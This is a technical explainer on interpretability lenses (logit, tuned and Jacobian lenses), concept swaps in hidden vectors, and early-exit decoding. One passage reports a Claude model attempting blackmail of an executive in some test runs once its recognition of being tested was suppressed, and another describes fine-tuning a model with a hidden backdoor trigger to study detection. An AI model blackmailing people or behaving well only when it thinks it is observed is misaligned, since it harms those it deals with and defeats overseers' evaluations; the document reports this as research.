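The final vector is the sum of $h_l$ and everything the later layers add. Call that second part $u_l$:

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_l + u_l$$

The logit lens sets $u_l$ to zero. This is a poor guess if the later layers add much the same vector every time, because the output projection then never receives a vector without it. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues replaces zero with a learned estimate, $(A_l - I)h_l + b_l$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This gives

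$$q_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

The vector $b_l$ supplies the usual contribution of the later layers, and the matrix $A_l$ can undo a rotation or rescaling. In the example above, a quarter-turn back would restore $(2, 1)$ exactly. Each layer has its own $A_l$ and $b_l$, which together are called its translator. Training leaves the model and $W_U$ alone and adjusts only the translator, to minimise

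$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_l)\big]$$

averaged over many texts. The target is the model's own final distribution, right or wrong, and not the token that actually came next. This gives the translator no reason to learn facts about language that the model itself doesn't know.

Training the translators takes little compute. They start as the identity, which is equivalent to the logit lens, and train for 250 steps on about 65 million tokens in all. A full set took under an hour on eight graphics cards. For the largest GPT-2, $A_l$ has 2.6 million entries, while a separate output projection for each layer would have 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training these projections took longer and often gave worse predictions.

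The tuned lens was tested on models of up to 20 billion parameters. Its predictions had consistently lower perplexity than the logit lens's and were much less biased, and it also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A translator trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a small loss. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

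Later work found similar gains. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), decoding the middle layers directly was accurate 5–8% of the time, and a learned linear lens raised this to 30–36%. But when *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the positions where a language model receives an image, they helped on only one of four pairs of language model and image encoder. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on that pair and did worse on the other three.

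### Does it show what the layer holds?

The translator is trained to predict the result of the later layers. Given the prompt "The currency of the country where the Colosseum stands is the", a middle layer may have identified the country as Italy but not yet worked out the currency. If the model's final prediction is "euro", the translator's loss is lower when the lens ranks "euro" first than when it ranks "Italy" first. A linear map can often produce this ranking, because vectors that represent Italy regularly precede "euro" in prompts about currency. The reader then sees "euro" before the model has computed it, and can't tell that the layer has identified Italy.

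*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, reports that the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the output on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps. The study found it less useful than the logit lens for inspecting those steps, and proposes the Jacobian lens, which uses measured effects on the output instead of a fitted prediction.

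Belrose and colleagues tested whether their lens depends on the same directions as the model. They searched for the directions in the hidden vector that most affect the lens output, erased each one, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This is good evidence that the lens doesn't rely on accidental patterns, but it doesn't answer the objection. Erasing the direction for Italy would change the prediction of "euro" in both the lens and the model, so the lens would pass the test while still displaying the wrong step.

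In a small example from *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, the model completes the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, where "the best of times" leads to "worst". The tuned lens decodes a feed-forward unit in layer 5 as "opposite", a step that never appears in the output, so the lens can reveal intermediate steps. But it also shows a unit in layer 3 promoting "worst", which ranks first only in the last three layers. The model may already be working towards the answer in layer 3, or the lens's translator may be predicting an answer the model has not yet computed.

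The same doubt applies to a result about early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the lens ranked one of the ten most frequent tokens first more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% for the model's final predictions. In almost 80% of those early cases, the top token changed in later layers. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with a guess based on word frequency and then refine it. But a translator that can extract little about the next token does best by predicting overall frequencies, which $b_l$ can supply, so common tokens would rank first even if the model made no guess. Gupta and colleagues ran ablations on the lens and maintain that the result reflects information in the early layers.

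Unlike the tuned lens, the logit lens isn't trained to predict the model's final output, and it can show intermediate steps that are neither input nor output. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama-2-13B as the model converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script of Hindi. In layers 20 to 40, the Latin-letter syllables "ka", "adu" and "va" appeared before the Devanagari ones. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern in its last ten layers across 130 words and five target scripts. This suggests that these models pass through a Latin spelling, but it doesn't show that they need one.

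Neither lens can show that something is absent. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming antonyms when added to its hidden vectors. Many steered the model well, yet the logit lens didn't connect them with the right answers. A tuned lens hardly helped. At best, it raised the share of relevant tokens among those returned from 3.4% to 5.3%. This tuned lens could only rescale each entry of the vector, so one with a full matrix might still decode some of the function vectors. Even so, a vector can have a strong effect without resembling any output token.

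A tuned lens is better than the logit lens for finding the layer at which the model's answer becomes predictable. On a model where the logit lens works, it is safer for finding intermediate steps, mainly in the later layers.

### Letter counts that never reach the output

An answer can be present inside a model and still have no effect on the text. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* by asking twelve open-weight models how often a letter occurs in a word. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

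The base models hardly seemed to count at all. On 10,000 prompts with correct answers split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, they scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", and Llama spread its answers evenly.

The hidden vectors nevertheless contained the count. Datta and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each layer and letter, and tested it on words left out of its training data. At the last token of the word, the classifier's count was correct more than 80% of the time at most layers, whether or not the model answered correctly. Accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, and in Qwen2.5-3B it was below 80% at every layer. Some of the information seems to be lost between the two tokens.

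Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens at that last position to measure, layer by layer, the gap in probability between the wrong answer the model finally gave and the correct one. The gap widened most near the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attribute a loss of about 4% of the probability to the feed-forward half of the second-to-last layer, 9% to attention in the last layer and 8% to the last layer's feed-forward half. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last feed-forward half accounted for nearly all of the effect, about 7.5%. The larger and instruction-tuned models showed a similar pattern. They conclude that late components suppress a correct answer that the model has already computed.

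The classifier results are stronger than the evidence for suppression. The lens curves come from about 100 prompts, all of which the model answered wrongly, so the gap had to end up favouring the wrong answer every time. The gap can also widen without the correct answer becoming less probable. If the wrong answer's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.60 and the correct answer's rises from 0.01 to 0.30, the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.30, but the correct answer is still half as probable as the wrong one. This can easily happen in late layers, where the lens distribution concentrates on a few tokens.

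Datta and colleagues also tested for causes directly with activation patching, which copies an internal vector from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another and checks how the output changes. The model answered the first prompt correctly, and the second prompt differed in its word, its letter or both. For most attention heads, copying changed the output by less than 5% of the gap between the two runs. Copying one late head in Qwen2.5-3B made the answer worse by 10–15% of that gap, which supports the idea of suppression but accounts for only a small part of it.

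No experiment in the study corrected the counting, so it is unclear whether disabling the late components would make the model output the right answer. If later layers outweigh the count, strengthening it where the classifier finds it may not change the answer either.

### Checks before trusting a readout

The first check is that the lens reproduces the model's output after the last layer, where the two are identical by definition. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a match of over 99%. Failing this check usually means there is a programming error. For example, Hugging Face's library returns the last hidden vector of many models with the final normalisation already applied, so code that normalises every hidden vector normalises the last one twice.

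*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which uses the lens to predict whether steering will work, found a final-layer anomaly of this sort. On geography prompts, the plain lens scored 0.002 at the last layer of a Qwen model, and a tuned lens scored 0.576. If the vector read at this layer really came from the end of the network, the plain lens would match the model's output and training would have nothing to correct. The gap therefore suggests a mistake in the normalisation or layer numbering.

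Tokenisation can also hide a result. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tracked "yes" and "no" through the layers by adding up the probabilities of each word's variants, with or without a leading space or a capital. For Qwen models it included the Chinese equivalents. When a word takes several tokens, at best its first piece appears. Gurgurov and colleagues took their tiger example from the older Llama 2 because Llama 3 splits Devanagari characters into fragments that are unreadable on their own.

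A readout also needs a baseline, since each layer favours some tokens regardless of the text. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) counts a concept as present if its token is among the top 100 at any layer, at either of two positions. With the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, up to 6,400 different tokens could meet this criterion, or about 5% of the vocabulary. Running the lens on unrelated prompts shows how often the concept's token ranks in the top 100 anyway.

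A second method can reveal whether a finding depends on the lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeated its plain-lens analysis with tuned lenses on 100 prompts not used to train them, and the results barely changed. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compared the plain lens with Patchscopes, which copies a hidden vector into a second prompt designed to make the model put its content into words. Over 8,864 reasoning steps, the two agreed about 76% of the time at middle layers. In all the other cases, Patchscopes found the answer and the lens missed it, so a positive result from the lens was much more reliable than a negative one in this comparison.

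Only an intervention can show that the model uses what the lens displays. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find that, on multiple-choice questions, Pythia-6.9B first places the valid options (A, B, C and D) among its top tokens and chooses between them in later layers. To test this, they copied a hidden vector from a question about whether a review was positive or negative into a run on a multiple-choice question. When they copied it into an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. From a certain layer on, it answered "positive" or "negative". This change came at about the depth the lens had indicated.

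In *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third after layer 20 at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Copying the vector from that position into the same layer of "The Colosseum is in the city of" changed the model's prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". This kind of patching replaces the whole vector, including what the lens doesn't show. Testing whether "France" or "Paris" made the difference would require changing only the part of the vector that corresponds to that word.

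## Reading and replacing concepts with the Jacobian lens

To test whether "France" or "Paris" in a hidden vector causes an answer, we need to know which direction corresponds to each word. The Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic published in July 2026, gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. We can use these directions to read a hidden vector, or to replace one concept in it with another without changing the rest.

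### What the Jacobian measures

The layers after layer $l$ turn a hidden vector $h$ into a final vector $f(h)$. The Jacobian of $f$ is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each entry of $h$ on each entry of the final vector:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}, \qquad f(h+\delta) \approx f(h) + J\delta$$

The approximation is good for a small change $\delta$ and gets worse as the change grows, because the layers are not linear.

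In the previous section's example, a layer rotated $(2, 1)$ to $(-1, 2)$, and the logit lens then ranked "cat" last. If the only remaining step rotates the vector back, it turns $(x, y)$ into $(y, -x)$, and its Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $(-1, 2)$ by $J$ gives $(2, 1)$, and the output projection ranks "cat" first again. The Jacobian is exact here because a rotation is linear. Unlike the tuned lens's correction, the Jacobian required no training.

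### From many Jacobians to one lens

A transformer has no single Jacobian. The matrix changes with the text, and a change at position $t$ can reach every later position through attention, so each pair of positions has its own. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues average all of these into one matrix per layer:

$$\bar J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\; t,\; t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right]$$

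They used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, similar to the model's training data. The lens then applies this matrix and the model's own last steps to a hidden vector:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\bar J_l\, h_l)\big)$$

Replacing $\bar J_l$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

Averaging over texts separates a concept's general effect on the output from its effect in a particular sentence. For example, strengthening "big" in a hidden vector may make "small" more likely after "The opposite of big is" and "large" more likely after "Another word for big is". These effects differ between texts, so they largely cancel in the average. The effect that most contexts share remains, which is to make the model more likely to output "big" or something close to it.

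Later positions matter because a model often computes information before using it. In "Miles Davis plays the", the token after "Davis" is "plays", but the hidden vector at "Davis" may already contain "trumpet", which attention can retrieve at "the". A lens that measured only the effect on the next token would give "trumpet" a low score at "Davis".

The readout therefore lists words that the hidden vector makes the model more likely to say at some point, in some context, rather than predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". When the model was partway through "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers, although the model went on to write "edly". The Jacobian lens was worse at predicting the next token than the logit and tuned lenses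 through most of the network.

The researchers found the same thing with an intervention. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and added the lens direction for "lightning" to the hidden vectors of the user's message. The model wrote "lightning" when it reported what it had detected, but not earlier in its answer.

Computing the matrix requires one backward pass, the computation that training uses to find gradients, for each row of the Jacobian on each text. The Jacobian has one row per entry of the hidden vector, so 25 texts and a vector of 4,096 entries require about 100,000 passes. Once the matrix is computed, reading a vector takes only one extra matrix multiplication. On Sonnet 4.5, a lens built from just ten texts outperformed the logit and tuned lenses in the researchers' tests, and adding more texts improved it modestly.

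### A direction for every token

The score of token $i$ in the lens is its row of $W_U$ multiplied by $\bar J_l h$. Leaving the normalisation aside, one can regroup this product:

$$w_i \cdot (\bar J_l\, h) = (\bar J_l^\top w_i) \cdot h = v_i \cdot h$$

The lens vector for token $i$ at layer $l$ is $v_i = \bar J_l^\top w_i$. In the rotation example, the lens vector for "cat" is $(0, 1)$. Its dot product with $(-1, 2)$ is 2, which is the final logit for "cat".

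The same vector can be used to push the model towards the token. Adding a small $\delta$ to the hidden vector raises the token's average score by about $v_i \cdot \delta$, which is largest for a given length of $\delta$ when $\delta$ points along $v_i$. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that $v_i$ remains the steepest direction after averaging over texts. This holds only for small changes and average scores. Edits that change an answer are usually large, so only experiments can show whether they work.

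### Why it differs from a fitted predictor

In the earlier Colosseum example, the tuned lens could show "euro" at a layer where the model had only identified Italy. The Jacobian lens instead measures how the model's output changes when the direction for Italy becomes slightly stronger. This change may favour "euro" in a text about currencies, but averaged over all kinds of text it mostly favours "Italy".

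The difference is less clear-cut in theory. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, point out that under certain conditions the average Jacobian is itself a fitted predictor. If $h$ follows a normal distribution and the average of the later final vectors is a function $f$ of $h$ alone, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$, so on this account the Jacobian lens approximates a linear prediction of the model's future final vectors.

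Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that hidden vectors are far from normally distributed, since a few of their entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The other condition fails too, because the final vectors also depend on hidden vectors at other positions. A fitted predictor can use any correlation between those vectors and $h$, while the Jacobian measures only the effect of changing $h$ with those vectors held fixed. The two methods can therefore give different readouts even when both are linear.

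Ostrow and colleagues also warn that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. They describe what survives the averaging with an exact product. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

$$\|\bar J_l\, v\| = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect on later final vectors, $\rho_\tau(v)$ is the fraction left after averaging over positions, and $\rho_c(v)$ is the fraction left after averaging over texts. Suppose a small change in one direction moves the final vector by $(3, 0)$ in half of all texts and by $(-3, 0)$ in the other half. The effects are large but average to zero, so the lens misses this direction. If a change in another direction always moves the final vector by $(1, 0)$, averaging leaves its effect unchanged.

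On four open-weight models, the directions the lens favours were consistently more coherent across positions and texts than random directions. The lens therefore suits concepts that a model handles similarly across contexts, and can miss information whose effect is strong but depends on context.

### The useful layers

Gurnee and colleagues measure depth on a scale from 0 to 100, regardless of how many layers a model has. In Sonnet 4.5, readouts are mostly noise up to a depth of about 38. From there to about 92, the lens shows topics, intermediate results and plans, and the same words often rank near the top at several neighbouring positions. In the last few layers, the readout becomes a prediction of the next token. The researchers compare the middle band to the "global workspace" that one theory links to conscious access in people, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

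In one calculation, the contents of the band changed with depth. Claude Opus 4.5 received the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", whose intermediate results are 21 and 42. The lens first ranked "21" at the top around depth 71 and "42" about eight steps later. The answer, "49", reached the top only in the final layers.

The researchers checked these depths without lens vectors. They averaged the hidden vectors from prompts in which the first result was 21, did the same for prompts with another result, and added the difference between the two averages to the hidden vector at a single layer. This changed the model's answer to match the new result around depth 71 but had no effect at earlier or later depths. The corresponding edit for 42 worked around depth 79. An edit to an intermediate result has to come after the model computes that result and before the next step uses it.

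The same concept can also play different roles at different depths. In another experiment, the model read a sentence that implied France without naming it, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the lens vector for "France" between depths 75 and 92 made the model less likely to output "France" in both tasks. Removing it between 38 and 54 hardly affected the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to output "France" when it had to name a different country. The model apparently uses the early representation to keep track of which answer to avoid.

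The noise in the early layers is harder to interpret. Those layers may contain no concepts in a form the model can put into words, or the average Jacobian may approximate the many remaining layers too crudely. Yan and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation in Qwen3-8B, where the approximation errors shrank steadily towards the end of the network.

Gurnee and colleagues have one piece of evidence, obtained without the lens, that the model's processing changes near depth 38. They gave the model blends of two countries' embeddings in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the hidden vector moved gradually from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about depth 38, it stayed close to one country, then switched abruptly to the other. This supports the location of the boundary in Sonnet 4.5, but the transition is more gradual in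 some models, so the band needs to be located separately for each.

### Exchanging two concepts

A coordinate swap replaces one concept in a hidden vector with another. Let $v_s$ be the lens vector of the concept to remove and $v_t$ that of its replacement, and place them side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$. The software first finds the two coordinates

$$c = V^{+} h$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. These coordinates say how much of $v_s$ and $v_t$ to add together to come as close as possible to $h$. The software then exchanges the two numbers, which the formula writes as $\sigma(c)$, and adjusts the hidden vector by the difference:

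$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Suppose the lens vectors are $(1, 0, 0)$ for "soccer" and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ for "rugby", and the hidden vector is $h = (2.6, 0.8, 5)$. The coordinates of $h$ are 2 for "soccer" and 1 for "rugby", because $2(1, 0, 0) + 1(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.6, 0.8, 0)$. Swapping the coordinates gives $h' = (2.2, 1.6, 5)$. The swap lowers the lens score for "soccer" from 2.6 to 2.2 and raises the score for "rugby" from 2.2 to 2.6. The third entry stays at 5 because both lens vectors are zero there.

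Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. At the colon just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the coordinates of "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every position, the model answered "Rugby" instead.

They repeated the test across fourteen categories, choosing replacements that were not already among the model's ten most likely answers. With lens vectors, the replacement reached the top five in 88% of trials.

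The researchers ran a control to test whether any direction associated with the concept would have worked as well. To build a separate vector for each concept, they prompted the model with "Tell me about" the concept, took the hidden vectors just before its reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each concept vector into a combination of up to 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens component typically had only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, or squared length.

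Swaps along the lens component put the replacement in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps along the remainder. The 5% effect also seems to have depended on the lens directions, because it fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values throughout the run. A direction's share of variance is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the model's output.

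These figures compare edits of equal size. In the original concept vectors, the lens component is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so equalising their lengths strengthens the lens component considerably. The result shows which directions have the most influence per unit of length, not how much each part contributes at its original strength. The task also favours the lens, because lens vectors are built from their effects on the words a model says, and the model only had to say a word.

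### Changing a step in the reasoning

Swapping a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer is a harder test. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's most likely answer changed from "8" to "6".

Across 50 such questions, each with one unspoken step, the swap produced the answer implied by the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

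The spider vector might contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer, starting at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier. If it had worked by changing the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

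The researchers also split vectors into the same two components on 90 questions, this time building the vector for each unspoken concept from other prompts that implied it. The lens component, which held 10–15% of the variance, changed the answer in 61% of trials, about as often as plain lens vectors did (60%). The remainder changed it in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's lens coordinates fixed. The remainder has a larger effect here than in the naming test, but again mostly because later layers convert it into the lens directions.

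The success rate depends heavily on the type of concept. A further test used the same swap for several questions, such as replacing "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The swaps produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between numbers never succeeded. Swaps failed most often when the original concept barely appeared in the lens readout, so checking the readout first can help avoid edits that are unlikely to work.

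### What a swap leaves unchanged

A swap may change the model's answers about a text without changing how it continues the text. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question. The model then answered that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

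Results were similar across eight passages, although "Spanish" or the corresponding language appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. The model evidently uses another representation of the language for writing. This swap is therefore not a reliable way to get French output, even though the readout makes it look promising.

Removing concepts also affects some tasks more than others. In one experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. Performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely fell, but accuracy on questions that required an unstated step fell sharply, to nearly zero with the widest band. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly.

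Removing lens vectors can also change how a model behaves. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a test scenario that gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive. After the researchers removed lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. They conclude that the model had held back partly because it recognised the test, although the edit may have worked partly by changing the wording of its written reasoning.

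### Concepts longer than a token

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens shows at best the first piece of a longer word, such as "black" for "blackmail". Some concepts may have no recognisable first piece. The readout is also a plain list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear in it without any indication of how they relate.

Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens for longer words and phrases. For each word, they take passages that lead up to it and average the model's hidden vectors just before the word would appear. They then subtract the average for other words and correct for directions in which hidden vectors vary a lot anyway. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German, but swapping the lens vectors for the names' first tokens did not.

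The template lens worked about equally well on concepts of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens got sharply worse as concepts got longer. But each word's template takes a few hundred runs of the model, and someone has to choose the words in advance. Because it learns from contexts where a word is about to appear, the template lens also sometimes gives the final answer early, as the tuned lens does.

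### How much comes from later positions

The researchers compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on six sets of prompts with known unspoken steps. The Jacobian lens found those steps more reliably on all six, by a modest margin on two-step questions and word associations and by a larger one on tasks such as planning a rhyme. The researchers also tried a version of the Jacobian lens that counts only a vector's effect at its own position. It was only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the gain comes from including later positions.

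This may understate how useful the same-position version is. The measure counts a step as found if it appears at any layer, and the logit lens already finds many steps in late layers. A version that reveals those steps in earlier layers does not score higher for it, although the difference matters to someone choosing where to intervene.

Yan and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in Qwen3-8B. They measured how strongly each position affects each later one and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total effect. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or its near neighbours, and others involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, much of the text. They then built lenses with and without the same-position effects, hoping that one would show upcoming tokens and the other would show concepts. The two abilities rose and fell together, so the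 researchers could not separate them this way.

### Reducing the noise

Even in the middle band, some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the cause is noise, missing vocabulary or real content that they fail to recognise. Readouts are therefore better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Noise matters more for edits than for reading, because a person can ignore an odd word in a list, but a swap adds the whole lens vector, including any part unrelated to the concept. Removing a poorly estimated direction may also leave some of the concept in place.

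One remedy is to average over fewer positions. When Yan and colleagues kept only the 10–20% of positions with the largest effects, the lens became noticeably better at finding intermediate concepts.

The R-lens changes the gradient computation, in which small errors can build up as gradients pass back through many normalisations and feed-forward layers. It treats each normalisation's divisor as a constant and simplifies the gradient through the feed-forward units. Only the backward pass changes, so the model's output stays the same. The Hugging Face page *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* reports that this gives cleaner readouts in early layers. The page offers matching Jacobian and R-lenses for eight open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-4B to the roughly 280-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with each lens built from 25 texts.

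The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts the hidden vectors at each layer into eight clusters and computes an average Jacobian for each. It then combines these averages, weighting each cluster by how well it reveals known intermediate steps in a set of practice questions. Unlike the ordinary lens, it therefore needs labelled examples.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared the two on Qwen3.5-4B. They fine-tuned the model to behave differently after a secret trigger, then used lenses to translate the resulting weight changes into words. At individual layers, the ordinary Jacobian lens usually ranked words describing the hidden behaviour higher than the logit lens did. It rarely improved the combined ranking across all layers, because it also favoured the same unrelated tokens at many layers. The J++-lens improved the combined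 ranking in all 12 settings. This gain can't come from fitting the lens to the hidden behaviours, because the practice questions had nothing to do with them.

There is also some evidence that lens vectors can change the behaviour of open-weight models. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) averaged the lens vectors of words expressing doubt and subtracted those of words expressing certainty. It did this separately for four kinds of uncertainty, including ambiguity and conflicting evidence. Pushing reasoning models along the resulting directions could make them hesitate even on simple questions. Combining many words should also average out some of the noise in each word's vector. However, the swap success rates above all come from Claude models, whose weights are not public, and may differ in smaller open-weight models.

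## Drawing tokens or randomness from intermediate layers

A lens turns an inner hidden vector into a distribution over tokens, so software can draw a token from that distribution and skip the remaining layers. This amounts to sampling from a different, shallower model. In the four-token example, the final vector gave "the" a probability of 0.16, while the vector one layer earlier gave it 0.47 under the logit lens. A sampler that stopped one layer early would pick "the" about three times as often. No temperature setting can make the two distributions match, because they rank the tokens differently.

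### Stopping when the prediction looks settled

The usual reason to draw a token from an intermediate layer is speed. In *SpecBound*, Wen and Feng (2026) projected the hidden vectors of a model writing a blog post about Hawaii. Many tokens, such as the "aw" that follows "H", were correct at shallow layers, while "H" and "tropical" needed deep ones.

Early exit takes advantage of the easy tokens. After a layer $l$, the software projects the hidden vector to a distribution $q_l$ and stops if the top token's probability reaches a threshold:

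$$\max_i q_l(i) \ge \tau$$

This test takes computing time too. In Gemma 3 4B, one multiplication by the output projection takes about a sixth of the arithmetic of a full pass, so six tests would take about as much as running the whole model. Another test needs less computation: it compares the hidden vectors before and after a layer, and the model stops early if they hardly differ. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM, 2022), an early and influential version of the method, tried both. On news summarisation, with the same tolerance for lost quality, the projection test made the model 2.57 times as fast, while the vector comparison made it only 1.01 times as fast.

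Early distributions can also be confidently wrong, because ordinary training penalises only the final one. Wen and Feng saw this at "H" and "tropical". Their remedy is to divide the logits at layer $l$ of $L$ by a temperature that is higher at shallow layers:

$$T_l = 1 + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{l}{L}\right)$$

Wen and Feng set $\alpha = 0.2$, so the temperature starts near 1.2 and falls to 1 at the last layer. How much a higher temperature lowers the top token's probability depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. At a temperature of 1.2, a probability of 0.60 falls to 0.58 if one other token holds the rest, but to 0.34 if 400 equally likely tokens share it. Wen and Feng also trained a separate projection for each intermediate layer, which took about two hours on four graphics cards.

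### The missing keys and values

Suppose a 32-layer model produces a token after layer 10. It never computes keys and values for layers 11 to 32 at that position. If the model then uses all 32 layers for the next token, attention in layers 11 to 32 has no keys or values for the previous position.

Shen and Zou (2026) tested four existing remedies in *River-LLM*. The software can compute the missing entries when a later token needs them, which gives up much of the saving. It can feed the hidden vector from the exit layer into every skipped layer and compute approximate keys and values from it, as CALM did. It can hide the earlier position from the deeper layers, which makes the text worse. Or it can prevent each token from going deeper than the one before it, so some tokens must stop before their predictions are ready.

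Their own method sends the token through all the remaining layers, but uses copies of those layers with 4-bit weights. These copies run 2.4 times as fast as the originals and produce nearly the same keys and values. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's speed from 25 to 45 tokens per second and lowered its accuracy from 78.2% to 74.4%. Running the whole model in 4 bits was slightly faster, at 47.5 tokens per second, but scored only 69.8%. A better compression method narrowed the accuracy gap, with 77.3% for their method and 76.2% for the whole model in 4 bits.

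On average, tokens left the full-precision layers after only 3 of the 32. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from compressing the weights, and the method still takes its tokens from the end of the network.

Stopping early is also harder when serving many users at once, because the software runs their tokens through each layer together. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) tested simple rules for what to do when only some tokens in a batch are ready to stop. Most of the accuracy was lost when the whole batch stopped as soon as one token or a majority was ready, and the batch almost never stopped early when it waited for all of them.

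### Training for early exits and checking the drafts

A model can learn to make usable predictions at several depths. The training program projects the hidden vectors of intermediate layers as well as the last and adds up the penalties:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_l a_l \left(-\log q_l(x_{t+1})\right)$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the actual next token, and the weights $a_l$ set how much each layer's prediction counts. *LayerSkip* (2024) combined such a loss with layer dropout, which skips layers at random during training so that the model relies less on the deep ones.

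Training makes $q_l$ a better prediction, but it still differs from the final distribution $p$. To get samples from $p$ at lower cost, LayerSkip used self-speculative decoding. The first few layers write several draft tokens, one after another. The remaining layers then process all the drafts in a single pass, which gives $p$ at every draft position and also fills in the missing keys and values. The software accepts a draft token $x$ with probability

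$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q_l(x)}\right)$$

At the first rejection, it discards the later drafts and draws a replacement in proportion to $\max(0,\, p - q_l)$.

This rule reproduces $p$ exactly. In the four-token example, the early layer drafts "cat" 17% of the time, and the software always accepts it because its probability under $p$ is higher than that. It accepts "the" one time in three. It rejects 38% of all drafts and replaces two thirds of those with "cat". The total probability of "cat" is $0.17 + 0.38 \times 0.66 = 0.42$, the same as in the full model.

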